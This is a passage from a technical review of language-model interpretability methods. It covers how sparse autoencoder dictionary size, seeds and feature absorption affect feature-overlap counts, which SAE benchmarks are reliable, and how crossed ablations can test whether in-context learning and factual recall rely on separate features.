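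Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination and activate only one at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If one task involves blue squares and another blue circles, the small dictionary gives the sets {blue, square} and {blue, circle}, with an IoU of 1/3. The larger dictionary gives {blue square} and {blue circle}, with an IoU of 0.

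Leask and colleagues found merged features by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A dictionary can also make two tasks look more alike than they are. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, describes a GPT-2 Large feature that responds to "too" in the sense of both "excessively" and "also". If two tasks each depended on a different one of these meanings, they would appear to share a feature. Levinson trained a new SAE with a penalty on feature directions that a meta-SAE could easily rebuild, and the two meanings got separate features. Overall, the new SAE had a modest 7.6% gain in an automated interpretability score, but its reconstruction error was 9.3% higher.

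Some features in a large dictionary have no counterpart in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues took features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried new information. More similar features tended to make it worse, because they duplicated existing ones. A larger dictionary may therefore reveal a shared feature as well as hide one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and they recommend trying several sizes.

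### Feature absorption

Splitting usually leaves easily recognisable features. Absorption is harder to notice because a broad feature seems to keep its meaning but stays off in some cases where it should be on.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to most tokens starting with "s", but not to "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active on that token, and its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes about the same amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

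The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" has direction (1, 0), "short" has direction (0, 1), and the activation on the token "short" is (1, 1). Using both features, each with a strength of 1, gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the single feature.

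Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption could remove a shared feature from a candidate set. Suppose a broad feature contributes to an in-context task on every prompt, but narrower features absorb it on 12% of prompts. It is then active on only 88% and fails Hoang and colleagues' 90% rule. For factual recall, a feature for French cities might be inactive on the token "Paris" while a "Paris" feature includes its direction. The binary mask could then select the "Paris" feature and miss the broader one.

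### When a split hides a shared feature

Suppose in-context learning uses features P and A, and factual recall uses P and B. The sets share one of three distinct features, so the IoU is 1/3.

In a wider dictionary, P splits into P1, which is active on in-context prompts, and P2, which is active on recall prompts. The sets are now {P1, A} and {P2, B}, so their IoU is 0. But P1 and P2 still point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the in-context prompts are lists and the recall prompts are sentences, the SAE might have split P by layout rather than by capability.

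Comparing the features' decoder directions would show the connection. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines several measures for comparing two dictionaries, which also work for two candidate sets. The *mean max cosine* takes each feature's highest similarity to any feature in the other set and averages the results. If A and B are at right angles to everything else, this average is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, down from 0.5 before the split. The *fraction paired* is the share of features whose best match is above 0.7, which is one half before and after the split.

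A stricter measure in the same work also requires the features' encoder directions to match. These directions determine when the features activate, so P1 and P2 would probably fail that test because they are active on different prompts. Features with similar decoder directions but different encoder directions may have come from a single feature that split.

Pairwise comparisons can still miss a connection. The "blue square" and "blue circle" features have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 if the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally strong. In other cases, no single feature in one set resembles any in the other, but the two sets cover the same space. For example, suppose one set has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has

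$$\tfrac13(2,2,1), \qquad \tfrac13(-2,1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(1,-2,2)$$

The highest cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 2/3, so no pair passes the 0.7 threshold, even though each set spans the whole three-dimensional space.

Principal angles detect this kind of overlap. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle that remains among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles $\theta_i$ satisfy

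$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(U^\top V)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. In the three-dimensional example, all three angles are 0°. For {P1, A} and {P2, B}, the cosines are 0.9 and 0, so the angles are about 26° and 90°. The two capabilities have one nearly common direction and one separate direction each.

Principal angles would not help with the RAVEL sets at their current size. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the smallest RAVEL set has 2,828 features. A set that large probably spans the whole space, which would make its principal angles with any in-context set 0°. Researchers would need much smaller sets, such as the highest-scoring features for each task.

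Pairwise similarities also need a baseline. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but the best match for a given direction among 12,900 random ones would have a cosine of about 0.08. SAE directions are not random, so a better baseline is the best-match cosine for other features that are about as active as the ones being compared.

### What changes when researchers retrain the SAE

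An SAE's weights start at random values, so a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations rather than as a complete list of the features a model uses.

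Larger dictionaries tend to be less repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds for a dictionary of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per input, which may account for part of the drop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% for a 15-feature dictionary trained five times.

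In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 to see which features recur across runs. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called features stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%. They also compared other SAE designs.

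| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

More training made the TopK features more stable, but about 8% remained unstable even with 10 billion tokens. These features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

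Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. So the SAEs had learned similar subspaces but divided them into different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the explanation can work, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not account for every unstable feature in a language model. The real subspaces are also large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a random direction's squared length on average, so some agreement between runs would occur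 by chance.

Both candidate sets in an overlap count come from the same dictionary, so instability doesn't automatically reduce the overlap, but it does make the count less predictable. Suppose in-context learning uses the direction (1, 0) and factual recall uses (0.71, 0.71), and two SAEs are trained on the same model. If one SAE learns the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), in-context learning needs only the first and recall needs both, so the IoU is 1/2. If the other learns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), in-context learning needs only the first and recall needs only the second, so the IoU is 0.

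The ReLU dictionary again provides the strongest evidence in Hoang and colleagues' results. It is the only one in which random sets would usually have shared features with the RAVEL set. ReLU is also the most repeatable design, so a new seed seems less likely to change its result than those of the other two, although the stability figures come from other models.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds whenever they evaluate an SAE. For an overlap count, that would mean giving the range of results over several dictionaries rather than a single number.

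### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

A dictionary can give repeatable results without containing the units that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. SAEs of four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A feature missing from the dictionary can't appear in either candidate set, so an overlap count misses it.

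They then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Hoang and colleagues studied, and compared them with three partly random versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only its activation thresholds and decoder.
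- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched the fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept. On RAVEL, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal, so its results don't show that random features work as well as learned ones. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. The frozen decoder is a stricter test, and it did clearly worse on RAVEL, scoring 0.57–0.62 compared with about 0.72–0.74 for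 the fully trained SAE. Those scores are still high for random directions. The RAVEL mask is itself trained and can draw on 73,728 features, so training can apparently find combinations that work even when no single direction means anything.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of trained SAEs. They trained SAEs on an ordinary GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Many features recurred across seeds for the ordinary model, but a far smaller share did for the random one. Automated interpretability scores did not reliably distinguish the two, since SAEs for the random model could also score well. Stability across seeds therefore reflects structure from the model's training, though the model does not necessarily use every stable feature.

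Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. Their frozen SAEs, which have random directions, would be a useful control for the overlap question. If the 90% rule and the RAVEL mask also selected sets with no shared features from a frozen SAE, the selection rules alone could produce the result that Hoang and colleagues report.

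### Which benchmarks are reliable

Researchers often choose a dictionary by its benchmark scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the measures in SAEBench by rerunning each on the same SAE with different random seeds, checking whether it could distinguish SAEs as they trained, and, where possible, comparing it with the truth on artificial data. The middle column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that researchers can trust.

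| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, larger version (five features) | 0.008 | Most reliable measure overall |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 | Detected small differences between similar SAEs |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Could not separate similar SAEs |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.075 | The best SAE changed with the training seed |
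| Targeted probe perturbation (top 500) | 0.039 | Scores fell as SAEs trained |
| Spurious correlation removal (top 500) | 0.086 | Scores fell as SAEs trained |

The last two measures remove features linked to a concept and check the effect on a classifier. Chanin advises against using either. RAVEL's combined score, which averages cause and isolation, passed the tests of noise and discrimination. But Chanin could not compare it with the ground truth, because his artificial data contained no cities or countries.

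That missing test matters because RAVEL can give a good score even to a frozen SAE, whose directions are random. A good score therefore shows that researchers can edit a fact with the dictionary, but not that the model itself uses its features. The larger version of sparse probing is more reliable for choosing between dictionaries, though it also had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

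### Using neurons instead

If neurons were interpretable, researchers could compare capabilities without training a dictionary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in an October 2026 post that most neurons represent one central concept and a few related ones, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The blog thezvi quotes the post at length.

One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. He concluded that it detects a V shape, though researchers had long treated it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which he calls *recursive generalization*. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each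 neuron) have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

thezvi considers the work important but overstated in some ways, and rejects the idea that the share of interpretable neurons has jumped from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not comparable. According to one reaction quoted there, interpretability researchers were much less excited than other people in the field. The evidence for the largest models was also still to come, in a companion paper.

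Looking for a single concept behind everything that activates a neuron is also risky, because a broad enough description can fit almost anything. A stronger test would be to use the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, including text that contains the proposed concept but none of the original examples.

If the claim holds up, comparing neurons would avoid problems with splitting, absorption and seeds, because neurons are part of the model. But a shared neuron could still be ambiguous, since in-context learning might use the neuron's main function while factual recall uses a secondary function derived from it. Neurons are inside the MLPs, while Hoang and colleagues studied the residual stream, which attention heads also write to. A comparison of neurons would therefore complement their result rather than replace it.

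### How to repeat the comparison

Researchers can find out how much an overlap count depends on the dictionary by changing one thing at a time, with the same prompts and selection rule throughout:

1. **Seeds.** Train at least five SAEs that differ only in their random seed, select the features again in each, and report the range of overlaps. Hoang and colleagues used one existing SAE of each design.
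2. **Width.** Repeat the comparison with, for example, 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features. If the overlap falls as the dictionary grows but the directions remain similar, splitting is a likely cause. Hoang and colleagues used only the largest of these sizes.
3. **Layers.** Test several layers, since the two capabilities may share features at some and not at others. Hoang and colleagues tested layer 12.
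4. **Design.** Compare SAEs that enforce sparsity in different ways. Hoang and colleagues did this with three designs, but they used the same two selection rules each time, so the agreement between designs does not rule out a bias from the rules.
5. **Direction similarity.** Report the mean max cosine and the fraction paired beside the IoU, and principal angles if the sets are small. Compare each with the result for equally active features outside the sets. Hoang and colleagues' overlap comparison counts only identical features.
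6. **Random directions.** Run the same selection on an SAE with a frozen decoder. Hoang and colleagues did use random controls in their ablations, but they took those features from the same trained dictionary, so the controls don't test the dictionary itself.

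## Testing separation by removing features

Removing features tests whether two capabilities depend on the same features more directly than counting the features they share. A count can't settle whether the capabilities are separate, because both may depend on a feature that the selection rules found for only one of them. If in-context learning and factual recall rely on different features, removing the features found for one should harm that capability without affecting the other.

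### The crossed design

A crossed ablation removes each capability's features in turn and measures both capabilities each time. The invented figures below illustrate the results we would expect if the two capabilities used separate features.

| Features removed | In-context accuracy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| In-context set | 20% | 93% |
| Controls for the in-context set | 94% | 95% |
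| Recall set | 92% | 30% |
| Controls for the recall set | 93% | 94% |

The controls are equally large sets of other features. The excess loss is the accuracy after removing a set's controls minus the accuracy after removing the set itself. For the in-context set, this is 94 − 20 = 74 points on the in-context task and 95 − 93 = 2 points on recall. For the recall set, it is 1 point on the in-context task and 64 points on recall.

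Other patterns are harder to interpret. Each pair of numbers below gives the excess loss in in-context accuracy, then in recall accuracy.

| In-context set removed | Recall set removed | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 74, 2 | 1, 64 | Each capability depends on its own features |
| 74, 60 | 55, 64 | Each capability depends on both sets, or the model needs both sets for almost any task |
| 74, 60 | 1, 64 | Recall also depends on the in-context features, or recall is easier to disrupt |
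| 74, 2 | 1, 3 | The recall set is incomplete, or other features can replace it |

In the last row, removing the recall set hardly affects recall, so the experiment may have missed the features that recall depends on. The lack of effect on in-context learning is therefore not evidence for or against separation.

The controls have to match the set in number, activation frequency and strength, because all three affect how far the ablation moves the activation. Suppose a set has 9 features that are each active on 95% of prompts. Removing it takes away an average of 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 active features per prompt, while removing 9 controls that are each active on 1% of prompts takes away only 0.09. Almost any frequently active set would look important in that comparison. Similarly, removing a feature of strength 10 moves the activation twice as far as removing one of strength 5. In a crossed test,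 the controls have to match on both kinds of prompt, because a feature that is always on at the end of a translation prompt may be off throughout a sentence about Paris.

### What Hoang and colleagues removed

Hoang and colleagues measured one of the four combinations, the effect of in-context features on in-context tasks. They removed each task's whole set at layer 12, at the final token of the prompt, and added the SAE's reconstruction error back. If $h$ is the original activation, $S$ is the set of features and $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the model continues from

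$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j v_j$$

If $S$ is empty, $h'$ equals $h$, so any loss of accuracy comes from the removed features and not from the SAE's imperfect copy. However, anything the SAE failed to capture remains in the error and still reaches the later layers, so the test can understate how much the model depends on the information a feature represents.

They tested only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. For each selected set, they also removed the 20 matched control sets described earlier. The table gives accuracy after removing the selected set, followed by the average for its controls.

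| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7%; 98.3% | 65.1%; 95.7% | 64.3%; 95.8% |
| Word Content | 76.5%; 93.4% | 18.4%; 93.6% | 19.9%; 94.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3%; 94.4% | 47.1%; 95.7% | 17.9%; 92.1% |
| Token Translation | 89.9%; 98.7% | 72.9%; 98.2% | 66.0%; 97.5% |

Removing any of the 12 sets lowered accuracy more than its controls did. The smallest gap, relative to how much the controls varied, was for Word Content in the ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was about four standard deviations below the control average. The model clearly depends on something in these sets.

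The controls can't match the selected sets exactly, though. Each selected set contains every feature that passes the 90% rule, so every control feature failed it. Most controls are therefore probably active somewhat less often than the features they are matched to, which exaggerates the difference. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points, but it could explain some of the 2.6-point gap for copying in the ReLU dictionary. Researchers could correct for it by also matching the length of the vector that each ablation subtracts.

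The ReLU sets had the weakest effects, with excess losses of 2.6 to 23.1 points, compared with 25.3 to 75.2 for TopK and 31.5 to 74.8 for Matryoshka. ReLU is also the only dictionary in which the lack of overlap with the RAVEL set is very unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest evidence from overlap therefore comes from the in-context features that matter least to their own tasks, and the overlap evidence for the TopK and Matryoshka sets is weak.

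The example prompt that Hoang and colleagues print has two labels, "find" and "our". If all the prompts had two labels, a model that had lost the mapping but still answered with one of the labels would be right about half the time. The Word Content result in the TopK dictionary is only 18.4%, so the model must often be giving some other word. The nine features may therefore help the model recognise that a label should come next, as well as which label is right. Counting wrong labels separately from other wrong answers would show how much of the loss comes from each.

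Hoang and colleagues don't report how removing the in-context sets affects the city–country prompts, or how removing the RAVEL set affects accuracy on either kind of task. They did ablate RAVEL features one at a time, but to study which way the logits moved. The swaps used to select the RAVEL set also changed recall, but they replaced a feature's strength for Paris, say, with its strength for Tokyo, rather than removing the feature. The paper's results therefore show that in-context tasks depend on the in-context features, but not whether factual recall does too.

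To test the missing combinations, researchers would need to choose carefully where to remove the features. The in-context features come from the final token and the RAVEL features from the city's name. Removing the RAVEL set only at the final token might leave recall intact, because later layers could still read the country from the city's name. Researchers should therefore remove each set at every position, or at both of these positions. They would also need a smaller recall set than the 12,900 features in the ReLU mask. They could rank those features by an attribution score, then remove the top 10, 30, 100 and so on to find how many it takes to damage recall about as much as removing the in-context set damages the in-context task.

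### Crossed ablations of other tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran crossed ablations on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a colour-matching task called CopyColors, and the easy and challenge versions of ARC, a set of school science questions. In IOI, the model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and must name the other person.

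They scored the model's parts on 1,000 examples per task, using integrated gradients, and took the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit was the set of parts that made the top 10% in at least half the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. Their *specificity gap* compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the others:

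$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. If a task loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 30 without one of the others, its gap is 30 points.

When the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average gap of only 0.7 points. With individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. This difference fits how much the circuits overlapped. Component circuits for different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while the average for neuron circuits was no higher than 0.12 in any model or setting. Some pairs of neuron circuits overlapped more, with an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56 for the two ARC tasks and up to 0.19 for other pairs.

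The component circuits overlap in large part because they consist mostly of MLPs. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components. MLPs made up 93.5% of its circuits, which means each circuit included about 22 of the model's 26 MLPs. Circuits for any two tasks will therefore share most of their MLPs, and removing that many is likely to ruin any task.

This complicates the common argument that two tasks use the same algorithm if they share many components. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. But the shared parts might be ones that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and one of them was an attention head that mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. To tell the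 two explanations apart, researchers need to remove the shared parts and test an unrelated task as well as the original two.

The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the model. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an average IoU of 0.23, less than half the IoU between different tasks' circuits under integrated gradients. With relevance patching, the specificity gap was 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons, so the gap was still much larger for neurons even though the circuits had changed.

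### Removing sparse features from Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani also ran the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the model that Hoang and colleagues studied. They used one SAE with about 16,000 features after each of the 26 layers and kept the reconstruction errors fixed. The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the number of neurons in the neuron circuits, and were about as specific. The mean gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

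Removing a task's own features eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's features eliminated an average of 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. The features are therefore only partly task-specific. Some of the loss from removing another task's features may be general damage, because the published figures imply that removing as many random features as the addition circuit contains reduced accuracy on addition by at least a quarter.

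Comparing CopyColors with ARC comes fairly close to comparing in-context learning with recall. Both are multiple-choice tasks in which the model answers with a letter, but the CopyColors prompt includes the object's colour, while in ARC the model has to recall the science. However, the published averages cover all the other tasks, so they don't isolate this pair.

Another problem is that the ARC features were selected using a corrupted prompt that contains the same question with the options reordered, so the attribution favours features that track which letter is correct. A feature that represents the scientific fact itself may be equally strong in both prompts and get a score near zero. To test separation, it would be better to change the question so that a different fact is needed.

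A removal test can miss the important features in another way, as it did on IOI. Removing the 256 features in the IOI circuit left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, a drop in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the features common to many IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt.

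Hoang and colleagues' 90% rule is even stricter about recurrence, so it could have the same weakness. Their ablations show that the recurring features often matter, but the small effect on copying in the ReLU dictionary resembles the IOI result. A crossed test should therefore include a version that removes the highest-scoring features for each prompt. Otherwise, it might show only that the two capabilities use different templates.

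### Why overlap and transfer can disagree

Other studies instead keep a circuit and corrupt everything else. If the circuit for task B preserves the model's performance on task A, it has high *cross-task faithfulness*. Hanna and colleagues compared this measure with overlap for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, including IOI, recalling a country from its capital, recalling a capital from its country, and naming a word's category (hypernymy). For each task, they used the smallest circuit they found that preserved at least 85% of performance.

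The two measures were strongly correlated, at 0.86 when overlap was measured by shared heads and MLPs. But moderate overlap predicted transfer between tasks poorly. The circuits for hypernymy and for recalling a country had a node IoU of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. The circuits for two versions of a number-comparison task had a similar IoU, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

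IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a difference like this. Suppose circuit A has 100 edges, circuit B has 300, and they share 90. The IoU is 90/310, or 0.29. Circuit B contains 90% of A and might well perform A's task, but circuit A contains only 30% of B. The hypernymy circuit was in fact much larger than the others. IoU also counts every edge equally, though some matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues note that the edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial, so two circuits that share it may have more in common than two that share a dozen minor edges.

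In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) applied both measures to ten tasks in five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3. They extracted circuits from 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task, keeping the top 2.5% of edges in the main analysis. Circuits for arithmetic and circuits for language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, had little overlap and low cross-task faithfulness. The broad division remained when they kept 5% of edges or used the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of performance.

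Their prompts separate a task from its surface form better than the prompts used to compare in-context learning with recall. In one task, the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3", and in another it does the same calculation written in words. The circuits for these two tasks were relatively similar. In a third task, the model sees the expression in numerals but only has to spell it out, and the circuit for this was not especially similar to the one for calculating. The required operation seems to matter more than the symbols in the prompt. Researchers could test recall the same way by asking for a city's country in several layouts, including one that looks like the in-context prompts, and checking whether the features depend on the capability or the layout.

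Circuit size affected the results here too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also do the arithmetic reasonably well when it contained 2.5% of the model's edges. In Qwen3-8B, spelling circuits transferred less well when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest adequate circuit, which suggests that the larger circuits contained edges that spelling didn't need. The grouping of tasks also varied between models. When they divided each model's tasks into two clusters, agreement between models averaged 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, but it was only 0.29 for one pair of models.

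How a task is classified can also influence the conclusion. Kisako and colleagues count hypernymy as a linguistic task, but Hanna and colleagues suggest that it resembles recalling a capital, because the model retrieves a property of a word in both cases. A claim that recall is separate from language would therefore depend partly on whether hypernymy was classified as language or as recall.

Two tasks can have low cross-task faithfulness and still depend on some of the same parts. Suppose task A needs edges 1 and 2, and task B needs edges 2 and 3. Each task's circuit lacks an edge the other task needs, so faithfulness is low in both directions, yet removing edge 2 would destroy performance on both tasks. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean strong independence, since a small number of edges may support several tasks. Only a removal experiment can test for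 this shared dependence.

### How ablation can mislead

A crossed ablation can also mislead, for example when the model has a backup. Suppose an in-context task depends on feature 1, and recall normally uses feature 1 too but can switch to feature 2. Removing feature 1 then harms only the in-context task, so the two tasks look separate even though they normally share a feature. The copying heads described earlier show that such backups exist.

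Researchers can fix this by adding a row to the crossed table for removing both sets together. If recall loses nothing when either set is removed alone but collapses without both, each set was compensating for the loss of the other. More generally, a combined loss well above the sum of the separate losses suggests a backup. Researchers should also measure the logit of the right answer, not just accuracy. If its lead over the next-highest logit falls from 6 to 1, accuracy doesn't change, but the model has lost most of its preference for that answer.

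A second problem is that zero ablation can put a model in an unnatural state. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that this can break the model even when the removed part is unimportant. Zero is often a normal value for SAE features, because most are off most of the time. A recall feature for France, for example, is off for nearly every other country. But the in-context sets consist of features that are on in at least 90% of prompts, so zero is unusual for them. Removing the in-context set may therefore do more unnatural damage than removing the recall set.

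Replacing the feature with its average strength, or with its strength on another prompt, keeps the activation closer to normal than setting it to zero. Li and Subramani repeated their component and neuron ablations using averages from corrupted prompts, and their conclusions did not change. The drops in accuracy were closely correlated with those from zero ablation, at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons under integrated gradients, and the average gap for neurons rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points. But using averages, like the swaps behind the RAVEL mask, removes nothing from a feature whose strength never varies. Features that pass the 90% rule may be constant in this way, so a crossed test should report results from both zero ablation and replacement.

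A third possibility is that removing features damages the model in general. If removing the in-context set harms recall, the set may contain features that recall specifically depends on, or features that the model needs to process any text. Matched controls help but can't fully distinguish these cases, because a feature that supports all language processing may matter much more than another feature that is equally active. Researchers should also test at least one task that needs neither capability, such as subject–verb agreement, and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. If removing the set lowers recall by 40 points and agreement by 38, there is little reason to describe the set as shared between in-context learning and recall specifically. That description is much more plausible if agreement falls by only 2 points.

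Finally, the two capabilities may differ in difficulty. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the true-or-false logic task was 51% before any ablation, so it had almost no room to fall, and the fact that removing the task's circuit did no damage tells us very little. Li and Subramani therefore expressed losses in Gemma-2-2B as a share of original accuracy when they compared features with neurons. Hoang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by testing only prompts that the model answered correctly. But two tasks can both start at 100% and still differ in how easily they fail. If the right answer leads by 8 logits in recall and by 2 in an in-context task, an ablation that cuts each lead by 3 leaves recall at 100% but makes the in-context answers wrong. Choosing prompts with similar leads and reporting the change in logits would make the comparison fairer.

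The crossed design also gives some protection against this problem. Kisako and colleagues cite a study of patients with a severe loss of grammar who could still do arithmetic. On its own, that result could mean that arithmetic is more robust. Finding other patients who had lost arithmetic but kept their grammar would make this explanation much less likely. In the same way, if in-context learning were just more fragile than recall, removing either set of features should harm it more than recall. Difficulty alone would hardly explain a result in which removing one set harmed mainly in-context learning and removing the other harmed mainly recall.

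## Evidence from attention heads, weights and steering

Studies of attention heads come closer to a full crossed ablation than Hoang and colleagues did with sparse features. Other researchers have edited a model's weights or steered it from one source of information to the other. These methods don't depend on counting shared features, so they avoid many of the problems with selection rules and dictionaries, but most of the studies don't test whether a model can learn a rule from examples.

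### Copying a fact, learning a rule and recalling a fact

If a prompt says that Paris is in Japan and then asks which country Paris is in, the model only has to copy from the prompt to answer "Japan". That differs from working out a code from examples, as in the Word Content task, and from recalling the country from training.

Most studies compare copying a fact with recalling one. Questions are *open-book* if they come with a passage and *closed-book* if they don't. In a *knowledge conflict*, the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, so the model's answer shows which source it used.

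Results about copying may not apply to learning a rule. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. Heads that copy from a passage could therefore be essential for open-book questions but matter little for following a code.

### Removing retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are attention heads that move information from a long prompt to the position where the model answers. Researchers usually find them by looking for heads that attend to the same word the model then produces. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that this method misses heads that attend to one word but help produce another. In their example, the prompt connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the right answer is "Yuki". One head attends to "Eiffel Tower" with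 a weight of 0.30 but doesn't raise the logit of "Yuki", while another attends with a weight of 0.08 and adds about 1.3 to that logit.

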